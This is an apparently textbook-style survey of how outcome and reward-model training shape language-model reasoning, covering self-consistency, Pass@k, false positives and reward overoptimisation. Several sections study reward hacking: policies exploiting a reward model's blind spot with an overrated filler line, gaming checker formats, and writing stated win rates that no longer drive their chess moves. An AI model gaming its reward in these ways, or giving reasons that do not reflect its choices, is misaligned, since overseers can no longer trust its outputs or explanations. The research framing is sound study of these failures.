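Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, tested a method they call self-consistency on four large models. The method samples many traces for each question and picks the most common final answer. They expected sound traces to agree on an answer more often than faulty ones, even when the sound traces took different routes. With 40 traces per question, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

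Voting only helps when some of the answers are right, and it works best when the wrong answers can differ from each other. The smaller UL2-20B never correctly joined the last letters of four words, and its accuracy stayed at zero with voting. On questions about whether a coin still showed heads after several flips, its accuracy was 50.4% without voting and 50.5% with it. Each question had only two possible answers, so all the wrong answers to it were the same.

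Suppose a model reaches 1,320 in 30% of its traces on the pump problem. Whether voting helps depends on the other 70%:

| How the model fails | Share of the most common wrong answer | Right answer wins with 40 votes | Right answer wins with 400 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors scatter evenly over seven wrong answers | 10% | 92% | Practically always |
| Many traces share one misconception | 45% | 13% | Almost never |

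In the second row, 45% of the traces turn 1.5 hours into 150 minutes and end in 2,040, while the remaining 25% end in scattered answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also notes that voting can succeed at 30% accuracy if wrong answers are diverse, and says that accuracy rises steadily with the number of votes. This is true of the first row, but in the second, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Even in the successful GSM8K test, a wrong answer won the vote on about a quarter of the problems.

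An outcome reward from a checker doesn't depend on wrong answers being scattered, since it scores the wrong answer 2,040 as 0 no matter how many traces reach it. Under the basic learning rule, the push against a wrong answer is also proportional to its probability, so a misconception shared by many traces gets the strongest push.

### One right answer, several derivations

The pump problem has one right answer but more than one right derivation. A proof or program can be correctly written in more than one way, so voting on them would need a way to tell whether two of them count as the same answer.

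A checker gives every right derivation the same reward, but training does not preserve the balance between them. Suppose a policy works out the litres day by day in 20% of its traces, adds up the minutes first in 10%, and goes wrong in the rest. Treat each of these as a single choice with its own logit, and follow the exact gradient, without sampling noise:

| Success rate | Day by day | Minutes first | Wrong |
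|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 90% | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| 99% | 92.5% | 6.5% | 1% |

The push on a right derivation's logit is its probability times the failure rate. The more common method therefore gets twice the push at the start, and its lead keeps growing. By the end, the other method is rarer than it was before training, although it never gave a wrong answer. A derivation with a 10% share is also missing by chance from 18.5% of groups of 16 traces, and it gets no reinforcement from those groups. A learned reward model would probably also score the two methods slightly differently, and training would then favour one of them for reasons unrelated to correctness.

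### Counting distinct traces

*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) looked for this narrowing in real models. It compared four versions of models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters: the base model, the base model after reinforcement learning, the base model after SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and the SFT model after reinforcement learning. All the rewards came from checkers.

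Each model wrote 256 solutions to every problem in three competition mathematics benchmarks (AIME24, AIME25 and AMC23). Matsutani and colleagues separated right from wrong solutions by the final answer. They measured the similarity of each pair with chrF, which scores the overlap in short strings of characters from 0 to 100. They merged similar solutions into clusters, stopping at an average similarity of 60, and counted the clusters.

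Reinforcement learning sharply reduced the number of distinct wrong traces, whether it started from the base model or the SFT model. It generally reduced the number of distinct right traces too. SFT added right traces and kept the wrong ones. The same pattern appeared in a smaller test on programming problems, and with another similarity measure and other thresholds.

One exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where reinforcement learning removed wrong traces but added right ones. Another was the 14-billion-parameter SFT model on AIME25 and AMC23, where reinforcement learning changed little and didn't improve accuracy.

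The number of wrong clusters drops partly because there are fewer wrong traces. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, the number of wrong traces among 256 falls from about 205 to 102, and fewer traces tend to form fewer clusters even if the model fails in as many ways as before. Similarly, some of the new right clusters after SFT may reflect more right answers. The loss of right clusters after reinforcement learning is stronger evidence, because it happened while the number of right traces was generally rising.

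Clustering by characters measures how varied the wording is, and only indirectly how varied the reasoning is. The same step written in different words can count as two different steps. If training gives a model a uniform style, the count will fall even if the model still uses every method it knew. The count also misses any derivation too rare to appear in 256 attempts. Because the clustering relies on final answers, a trace that reaches the right answer by a lucky guess counts as right.

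In a second analysis, which depends less on exact wording, Matsutani and colleagues split the traces into sentences and sorted them into 2,000 kinds using a language model's numerical summary of each sentence. The frequencies of these kinds fall roughly exponentially from the most common to the rarest. Reinforcement learning made this fall about 2.5 times as steep, while SFT reduced its steepness to about a third. The models used much the same kinds of sentence after reinforcement learning as before, but SFT considerably changed which kinds they used.

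This supports the view that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's existing habits. It is weaker evidence about SFT in general, because the examples came from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, and the study did not give the two methods the same training data. SFT on a model's own solutions could hardly introduce as many new habits.

### Do base models catch up?

If training thins out right derivations, some problems may lose their only one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by measuring Pass@k (success in at least one of k attempts) before and after training. In one run they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and a checker on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

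| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model does much better than the base model with one attempt but worse with 256. Yue and colleagues found the same reversal across several model families, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They also read the traces for some of the hardest problems. For most of those the base model solved, it had produced at least one sound derivation.

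The same training can produce both trends. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 10% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to zero. Average Pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, while average Pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

The lists of solved problems suggest something similar. On AIME24, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a group of programming problems, the trained model failed to solve four that its starting model had solved, and solved one that its starting model had not. Yue and colleagues also measured the probabilities the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions to two problems, and found that they were high. By contrast, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored higher than its base model at every k.

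Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more reliably find solutions it could already reach, but gives it no fundamentally new reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly reports that training with checkers changes what a model writes without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

The conclusion about new reasoning goes further than the Pass@k results allow. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so no solution is strictly absent from the base model. The model could fail a problem 1,024 times in a row and still have a success rate of up to about 0.3% on it. "New" can therefore only mean new within some number of attempts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also gives the opposite caution, that a gain that persists at large k shows the model can solve more problems but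 doesn't prove that its strategies were missing before.

### Gains hidden by losses

The total number of solvable problems can also fall while training makes new ones solvable, if it loses more than it gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems with a checker. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number stopped being solvable later. Luck may explain some of the gains. If a model solves a problem 0.2% of the time, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and it may well succeed in another 256.

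They attribute the losses to most training going to problems the model can already solve. If one trace in eight is right, Pass@256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can't raise Pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the policy on the solutions it already produces most often, with side effects on other problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, average Pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

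Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems where all eight traces had failed. They gave every failure a score of −1 and, unlike ordinary GRPO, did not subtract the group's average. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks, which is better evidence than the individual entries. With no successful trace to reinforce, training could only make the sampled failures less likely. The probability taken from those failures went to other traces, some of which were evidently right.

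The method they built on this idea weights each problem by how much it could still add to Pass@k. A model trained this way solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 after GRPO. But its first-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 was lower than GRPO's, at 75.6% against 77.5%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly recommends sharpening the policy on easy problems and preserving its variety on those it can barely solve.

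Chen and colleagues also warn that some of the early gain in Pass@1 comes from models learning to put the answer where the checker can detect it, not from reasoning. A more lenient checker improved the base model's results on every benchmark.

### Longer training and chained skills

ProRL, by Liu and co-workers, is the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, summarize its claim that prolonged reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. According to Matsutani and colleagues, the run lasted 2,500 steps, compared with the 450 in the table above. But it started from a small model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so it had more varied material to work with than an ordinary base model.

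Longer training alone can't be the answer, because Chen and colleagues found that later passes over the same 7,500 or so problems did harm. Their model could already solve most of those problems. More steps presumably help only while the training set still includes problems the model rarely gets right.

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, accept in a blog post that reinforcement learning often just sharpens the base model. They expect this when traces are short (under about 8,000 tokens), the training problems are narrow and the reward is only 0 or 1. They cite studies in which scores on easier benchmarks improved even when the reward was a majority vote, which can only make a model's most common answer more common.

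In their own earlier work, policies trained on outcome rewards rarely solved hard problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, while policies that also received a learned reward for progress at each step solved many of them. This is one of the few results in the dispute that involve a learned process reward, and it suggests that such rewards help policies find new solutions.

Setlur and Kumar argue that training discovers something new when it chains skills the model already has, such as attempting a solution, checking it and revising it. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 20% chance of success, and the model always notices a failure but starts again after only 10% of them. It succeeds in 22% of its traces. If training raises the chance of starting again to 95%, it succeeds in 83%. The chance that it starts again after each of nine failures in a row rises from one in a billion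 to 63%, so the trained model can produce long traces that it would almost never have produced before.

Pass@256 would nevertheless show no gain, because 256 separate attempts by the base model would almost certainly include a success too. Chaining extends what a model can solve only if it lets the model keep the parts that were right. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how small improvements can then make long problems solvable, since the chance of solving the whole problem is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a model has a 60% chance of success on each step of a 20-step problem, it has about a 4% chance of producing at least one correct solution in 1,024 traces. If its success rate on those same steps rises to 90%, it has an 87% chance in only 16 traces.

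### A test in which every step can be checked

Ordinary language models are trained on so much text that nobody can be certain which methods they had already learned. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. Its rules replace short strings of letters with single letters, so that "dff" may become "b" and "ae" may become "c". They first trained the model to apply one rule at a time, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce long strings to a target letter within 256 tokens. The model received a reward of 1 for a correctly formatted trace that ended in the right letter.

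On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than 256 tokens. At the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each, while the trained model reliably solved problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one step. For example, with the rules "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a", it could rewrite "bae" directly as "a". These valid shortcuts started to become more common after about 5,000 training steps, and the model kept reusing them.

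SFT on the model's own successful traces improved results faster at first and then stalled. It also led to many invalid shortcuts, because it trains the model to copy everything in a successful trace, including faulty steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO led to far fewer, which supports the earlier argument that training on outcomes doesn't necessarily reinforce the mistakes in successful traces.

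The result also held when Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, was trained to simplify logic circuits. SFT first taught it to remove one gate at a time. After reinforcement learning with a checker, it was tested on four levels of circuits that were too long to simplify one gate at a time. With 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each level. The SFT model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. Every success contained a valid shortcut, and one kind of shortcut that training had never required worked in 7 of 9 circuits.

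These derivations are new for practical purposes, but the limit on length did much to make them necessary. With more room, the starting models might have solved many of the same problems step by step. The shortcuts also depended on earlier training, since reinforcement learning never reliably produced them when the small model had seen the same rules mostly in isolation rather than in long runs of reductions.

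Outcome training both removes failures and adds solutions, though the evidence for removal is much stronger. Wrong traces become less frequent in almost every experiment, while new solutions have appeared where the model already had the component skills and training continued on problems it could not yet solve. Standard training also discards some correct derivations. This makes little difference if a user takes the first answer, but it matters if the user samples hundreds of solutions and has a reliable way to pick the right one.

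## Can a right answer reward wrong reasoning?

A checker that judges every final answer correctly can still reward bad reasoning. In the pump problem, a model might write "Monday: 90 × 12 = 1,180. Tuesday: 20 × 12 = 140. Together: 1,320." The first product is 100 too high and the second 100 too low, so the errors cancel and the trace earns the full reward. Researchers call such a trace a false positive.

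The same thing happens on hard problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace by the base model Qwen2.5-32B for a problem from the 2024 AIME. The problem asks for the largest number that is less than the square of one diagonal for every rhombus with its corners on a given hyperbola. The model assumes without justification that the rhombus is a square, which would give 960. It also puts a corner too far from the centre, which halves the result to 480, the correct answer.

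A false positive need not contain a false statement. Asked for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, a model could notice that the first few sums are 1, 4 and 9, guess that they are always squares, and answer 10,000. The guess is correct, but the trace skips the proof. (This is why Uesato and colleagues counted trace errors separately from wrong answers.)

### When flawed traces lose out

One lucky trace gets rewarded, but training responds to how often each kind of reasoning succeeds. Suppose half of a model's traces for a question are sound, and 80% of those reach the right answer. The average GRPO score of each half then depends on how well the flawed half does:

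| Success rate of flawed traces | Average score of sound traces | Average score of flawed traces |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.60 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | −0.33 | +0.33 |

In the first row, a flawed trace that reaches the right answer by luck scores +1, the same as a sound trace that succeeds. But four in five flawed traces fail and score −1, so training makes flawed reasoning less common. In the second row, training favors neither kind. The third row is more plausible than it looks, because a careful derivation has more steps than a shortcut and so more chances for error.

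Wen and colleagues prove the general version. Let p be the share of sound traces, α the chance that a sound trace reaches the right answer, β the same chance for a flawed one, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average scores are

sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ  flawed: −p(α − β)/σ

Sound traces therefore score above zero whenever α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues call this condition the Logic Prior, because they expect a base model to have gained enough knowledge and logic in pre-training for sound reasoning to reach the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. They concede that the condition can fail if a base model holds a bias or false belief that happens to produce right answers, and training could then reinforce that bias or belief.

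They also conclude that the share of sound traces rises at every round of training, which is too strong because β is an average over all flawed traces and can hide a shortcut that always works. In the odd-number example, suppose that 10% of traces prove the formula, 20% guess it from the pattern, and 70% get the answer wrong. Proofs always succeed (α = 100%) and flawed traces mostly fail (β = 22%), so the condition holds. But the proof and the guess start with the same shares as the two right derivations of the pump problem, and the guess crowds out the proof just as the more common derivation crowded out the other. By the time 99% of answers are right, proofs are down to 6.5% of traces, even though α has stayed above β throughout.

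So the theorem explains why outcome training removes flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer unreliably, but it doesn't show that training removes flawed reasoning that reaches it reliably. A training run analysed by Wen and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with a checker and a GRPO-style recipe called DAPO, and had a language model judge the reasoning. On the training questions that the policy learned to answer almost perfectly, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose, but its median was only about 0.7 after 400 steps. Once every trace in a group has the right answer, all the scores are zero, so a reward for answers can't correct the remaining flaws.

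### Counting only sound solutions

False positives also complicate the dispute over whether base models catch up with trained ones, because lucky guesses inflate Pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 64% of the problems right within 1,024 attempts at each.

Wen and colleagues propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a published model trained from it with a checker. The base model caught up on ordinary Pass@K, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was wider on the 2025 problems, which appeared too late to be in the base model's training data.

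The trained model's lead was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model could solve those problems with sound reasoning given enough attempts. On a set with many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which started from a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, had no clear lead in mathematics at large K, even when only sound solutions counted. In programming, where tests make it hard to pass by guessing, reinforcement learning raised ordinary Pass@K for two models of this kind.

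The results depend heavily on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model called DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. It gave three verdicts on every trace, and Wen and colleagues report results for traces that passed at least one, most or all of them. They also read cases in which a model reached a few right answers but the judge accepted none of its reasoning. Reading those cases can reveal sound solutions that the judge wrongly rejected, but not flawed ones that it wrongly accepted. Wrong acceptances matter a great deal when a model makes many attempts at a problem. If the judge accepts a flawed trace 10% of the time, and ten flawed traces reach the right answer, there is a 65% chance that at least one will be counted as sound. Requiring three positive verdicts would cut this to 1% if the verdicts were independent, but one model asked three times will presumably repeat some of its mistakes.

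A second test depends less on the judge. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on traces from successive stages of training and measured the resulting models' accuracy on AIME problems. Traces from later stages produced more accurate models, and fine-tuning on traces from the finished model nearly reproduced that model's first-attempt accuracy. Even the traces in which the judge had found errors produced better models as training went on. This is decent evidence that something in the traces improved, but a trace can be useful for imitation and still contain a wrong step.

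### Guesses among five options

A model is most likely to reach a right answer by luck on multiple-choice questions. In *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, Schumann and Riezler (2025) trained a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters on AquA, a collection of mathematics questions with five options each. They used rewards from a checker and trained with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation. A language model judged the reasoning behind right answers on 200 questions from each test set.

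| Test set | Right answers, before → after | Sound reasoning among right answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 41.9% → 58.9% | 47.0% → 63.7% |
| GSM8K, as multiple choice | 55.6% → 77.4% | 66.0% → 71.2% |
| MATH, as multiple choice | 45.1% → 62.5% | 45.7% → 46.3% |

On AQuA, training improved both the answers and the reasoning, as Wen and colleagues would expect. On MATH, the model gave many more right answers, but the reasoning behind them was hardly any sounder. Multiplying the two columns suggests that, on MATH, sound solutions grew from roughly 21% to 29% of all traces and false positives from roughly 24% to 34%.

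Schumann and Riezler attribute part of the problem to questions the model can't solve. If one trace in a group of 32 is right, ordinary GRPO gives it a score of +5.6, compared with +1 for each correct trace when half the group is right. But on a question with five options, one right answer in 32 is fewer than blind guessing would produce on average, so the trace with the largest score is also the one most likely to be a fluke. They therefore multiply each score by the probability, given the group's results, that the model's true success rate on the question is better than chance. That probability is about 0.6% for one success in 32 and nearly 100% for 16.

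This raised the share of sound reasoning by a further 1.3 points on AQuA, 2.3 on GSM8K and 3.7 on MATH. The gains are small, and the method requires knowing the rate of lucky guesses, which isn't known for open questions.

### Better moves, worse reasons

The clearest case against judging reasoning by its outcome comes from chess. A chess program can check most of what a model writes about a position, so Kim, Wang and colleagues could measure moves and stated reasons separately without using a language model as a judge (*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, 2026).

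They first fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 positions, using traces in a fixed format. Each trace contains three candidate moves, whether each one captures a piece or gives check, a prediction of how play would continue, an estimate of the chance of winning, and finally the chosen move. They then trained the models with GRPO on chess puzzles. The outcome reward came from a learned network with 270 million parameters, which estimates the chance of winning after the chosen move and does not take the reasoning as input.

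The table compares the models' stated win rates with those from Stockfish, a strong chess engine. The last column gives the share of positions in which the model chose the move its own analysis gave the highest win rate.

| Model | Training | Best move found | Error in stated win rates | Choice fits own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | SFT only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Outcome reward | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
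| Qwen3-8B | Outcome and claim rewards | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Outcome reward | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Outcome and claim rewards | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

With the outcome reward alone, both models found the best move about two and a half times as often, but their stated reasons got much worse. After this training, the Llama model contradicted its own analysis or left it incomplete in more than two thirds of positions.

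The size of the effect is hard to interpret because a missing win rate counts as an error of 100 points. In the same experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model still found the best move 54.6% of the time, but its average error reached exactly 100 points and its agreement fell to zero, presumably because it had stopped stating usable win rates. The figures therefore mix false claims with missing ones. Kim and colleagues saw both, including traces that gave nearly the same win rate for every move and others that invented a forced mate in ten. At least one kind of claim became more accurate, as Qwen3-8B improved from 65.1% to 93.6% at recognising which moves give check.

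The third row for each model shows the remedy, which Kim and colleagues call verifiable process supervision. The fixed format lets a simple program pick out each claim and compare it with the rules of chess or Stockfish's stored analysis. The model is rewarded for accurate claims as well as for its move, and the reward weights shift during training towards the kinds of claim with the most remaining error. The reasoning became more accurate than after SFT, the moves were as good as with the outcome reward alone, and each round of training took only about 3% longer. When Kim and colleagues instead had GPT-4o-mini score the reasoning during training, two other language models rated the resulting traces lower on every quality they judged. Checked claims seem to be the better reward where checking is possible, but few domains have a tool like Stockfish to check them against.

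A smaller test on GSM8K gave a milder version of the same result. Outcome training with a checker raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 44.6% to 76.0%. The share of correct calculations in its traces barely changed (63.8% to 65.8%), but the share of final answers that matched the trace's conclusion fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. With rewards for correct calculations and for consistency added, accuracy was 76.3%, 90.5% of calculations were correct and 88.9% of answers matched.

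### Text that no longer does anything

A chess player can see a good move without estimating its win rate, and the trained models probably could too. Kim and colleagues tested whether the models relied on the win rates stated in a trace by changing them so that a different candidate move ranked highest. The model trained with claim rewards then changed its move in 93.6% of positions, while the model trained on outcomes alone did so in only 41.5%, so its choice mostly did not depend on the stated win rates.

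Reasoning that a model still writes but no longer uses is sometimes called vestigial, after organs that have lost their function. Uniform credit helps to explain how it arises. Suppose that early in training, traces that compare win rates succeed 40% of the time and others 20%. Comparing has a positive advantage, so it becomes common. Later the policy learns to recognise strong moves directly and succeeds 55% of the time whether or not it compares win rates. The advantage of comparing is now zero. Successful traces reinforce the comparison and failed ones discourage it, but these effects cancel on average, so the reward neither keeps it nor removes it. At this stage the reward penalises a false win rate no more than a true one, so the numbers can drift from the true values.

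Other leftovers never had a use, such as a stock phrase that chance reinforced in a small group of traces.

A length penalty would remove much of this text, since a trace without it would earn slightly more reward. But the penalty can't make the remaining claims true, and if the policy can answer without writing anything, it will eventually favour writing nothing. Losing the trace doesn't matter to someone who only wants the move, but a vestigial explanation may be worse than none for anyone who reads the trace to learn why the model chose that move.

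### When final answers teach the right steps

Chess and competition mathematics differ in how much a correct step helps. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, make this precise for a simplified model. At each step the policy picks one of several skills it already has, such as adding two digits, and a checker sees only the final result. For each skill at each step, they define the ratio

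ρ = (chance of success if the policy picks the skill) / (chance of success if it doesn't)

Training makes a skill more likely if its ratio ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. If the right skill's ρ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin at every step, and every wrong skill's ρ stays below 1, training finds the whole correct chain. The number of rounds required grows only with the square of the chain's length.

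The margin depends on how well the model recovers from wrong steps. Suppose each wrong step leaves only a fraction λ of the chance of success. The ratio for the right step is then at least 1/λ. If λ is 50%, a right step at least doubles the chance of success. If the model usually recovers and λ is 90%, a right step may raise that chance by only 11%, and the bound on training time is five times as long. Training therefore puts less pressure on a model to avoid errors if it repairs them well, as the conversion error in the pump problem suggested.

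In the worst case, the margin almost disappears. Suppose the answer is the product of a hidden subset of 20 numbers, each 1 or −1. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time, so a correct decision about one number helps only if the other 19 decisions are also correct. For a policy that starts by choosing at random, the margin is about one in 500,000. Barzilai and colleagues doubt that ordinary reasoning problems are like this, because a partly correct chain usually improves the chance of a right answer in those problems.

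Training can also keep rewarding wrong steps permanently. In their smallest example, the question is the digit 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The checker always accepts "1, 1", accepts "2, 2" only when the question is 1, and rejects any mixture. Let p be the chance that the model writes 1 at each step. Writing a 1 succeeds if the other digit is also 1, which has probability p. Writing a 2 succeeds if the other digit is also 2 and the question is 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. These probabilities are equal at p = 1/3, and a model that starts above that point learns the perfect solution, "1, 1". If it starts at p = 0.3, writing a 1 succeeds with probability 0.30 and writing a 2 with probability 0.35, so the model drifts towards "2, 2" and settles at 50% success. More samples wouldn't help, because even the exact average reward favours writing a 2.

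The trap arises because the wrong steps compensate for each other, as the two errors in the pump problem do. If a model always made both errors, correcting only the second would give 1,180 + 240 = 1,420 and lose the reward. Slips of that kind are too arbitrary to become a habit, but a false belief and an unjustified adjustment that compensates for it could. In a real network the steps also share parameters, so the threshold of one third is specific to the example.

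### What makes sound reasoning pay

The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because the tasks reward different things. On a hard AIME problem, a correct derivation is usually the most reliable way to get the answer, so sound written steps succeed more often. In the chess puzzles, the model could find good moves without accurate win rates, so the reward did not depend on their accuracy. Training makes sound reasoning more common when the answer depends on the written steps, no flawed method works equally well, and the base model already gets enough steps right in the same solution for each correct step to improve the chance of a right answer.

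A trainer can discourage shortcuts by including problems on which they fail. For example, when every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the largest possible number of regions is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points, but 31 for six. A policy that guesses from the pattern would answer 32 and lose the reward. The number of such traps needed depends on how reliable the sound method is. If proofs succeed 90% of the time, and guessing always works on ordinary problems and never on traps, then proofs earn more on average only when traps make up over 10% of the set. This assumes the policy can't recognize the traps. If it can, it could learn to write proofs only for those problems and keep guessing on the rest.

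Where no such problems exist, the reward has to distinguish sound reasoning from flawed reasoning. Comparing final answers can't do this, but a learned reward model sometimes can. Schumann and Riezler trained an ORM only on the final answers of their small Llama model, then used it to choose among AQuA traces that all had the right answer. The chosen trace had sound reasoning 67.3% of the time, compared with 47.0% for a random choice and 79.5% for the best possible choice. This rose to 70.0% when they gave less weight to successes on questions the Llama model probably couldn't solve. The ORM had presumably learned what failed traces look like, and false positives look similar. But Schumann and Riezler used the ORM only to choose among finished traces, not to train a policy.

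## What happens when the learned reward model is itself wrong?

Schumann and Riezler's ORM only had to choose among existing traces. When a policy trains on a reward model's scores, its traces drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. The argument for a single score is that it can penalise many kinds of failure that nobody has listed, but it can also reward many others.

### How one blind spot takes over

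Suppose a policy solves the pump problem in 30% of its traces, which the reward model scores at 0.90. Another 69% contain errors that the reward model detects, and these score 0.10. The remaining 1% reach a wrong answer but add "A second method gives the same result", a line that the reward model overrates, so they score 0.95.

Trainers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the starting policy's probability for each trace by e^(λ × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. The weaker the penalty, the larger λ is.

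| λ | Sound | Plainly wrong | Wrong with the extra line | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 92% | 4% | 4% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 50 | 71% | 0% | 29% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 17% | 0% | 83% | 0.94 |

The average score rises in every row, while accuracy climbs to 95% and then falls to 17%. Testing the reward model on the starting policy's traces would hardly have revealed the problem, because the model misjudges only 1% of them.

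### The overoptimisation curve

To measure this effect in real models, researchers need a true score for comparison, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label pairs of answers to general instructions, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they trained a GPT-3 policy with PPO on a proxy's scores and used the gold model to score the policy's answers. The tasks did not involve long reasoning traces.

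At first the gold score rose with the proxy score. Then it peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score followed the curve

R = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting one. The divergence is the average, over texts the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each text has become. The constants α and β describe how fast the policy gains and how soon it starts to lose.

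With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when d = e^(α/β − 1) = 4.5, and the whole gain is gone by d = e^(α/β) = 12.2. Because β is in an exponent, small improvements to the reward model have a large effect. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak to d = 10.3 and raises it to 3.1. In the experiments, larger proxy reward models had a smaller β and nearly the same α.

More data also helped, but even large proxies were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at about the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

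Gao and colleagues also used the proxy to pick the best of n answers without training the policy. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's pick from 10 answers was "A sponge". Its pick from 100 was about a tornado and had nearly four times the proxy score, but the gold model rated it below the policy's average answer. Its pick from 30,000 described a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge, so the gold model apparently makes errors too. They acknowledge that their experiments leave out any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

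Random noise alone cannot explain the falling part of the curve. Suppose a score is the true quality of an answer plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If an answer scores x above average, its true quality is on average above average by

x · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real, so a higher score still means a better answer. Quality falls only if the reward model errs in a particular direction. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in that data, the reward model may keep favouring length after extra length has stopped helping.

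Later work has extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

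√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Moving much further than log M brings no extra gain and risks overoptimisation. Where data set the limit, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, for instance from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward followed √log M closely. The results clearly rule out growth proportional to M or √M, but for the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well as √log M. They also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so the formula still needs to be tested on a policy in training.

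### When extra steps hide an error

A PRM gives a policy more scores to exploit, and much depends on how the trainer combines them. Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards up, so a step gets credit for all the step scores that follow it. In this table, the PRM gives invented scores to four responses to the pump problem:

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound trace | Four steps at +0.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
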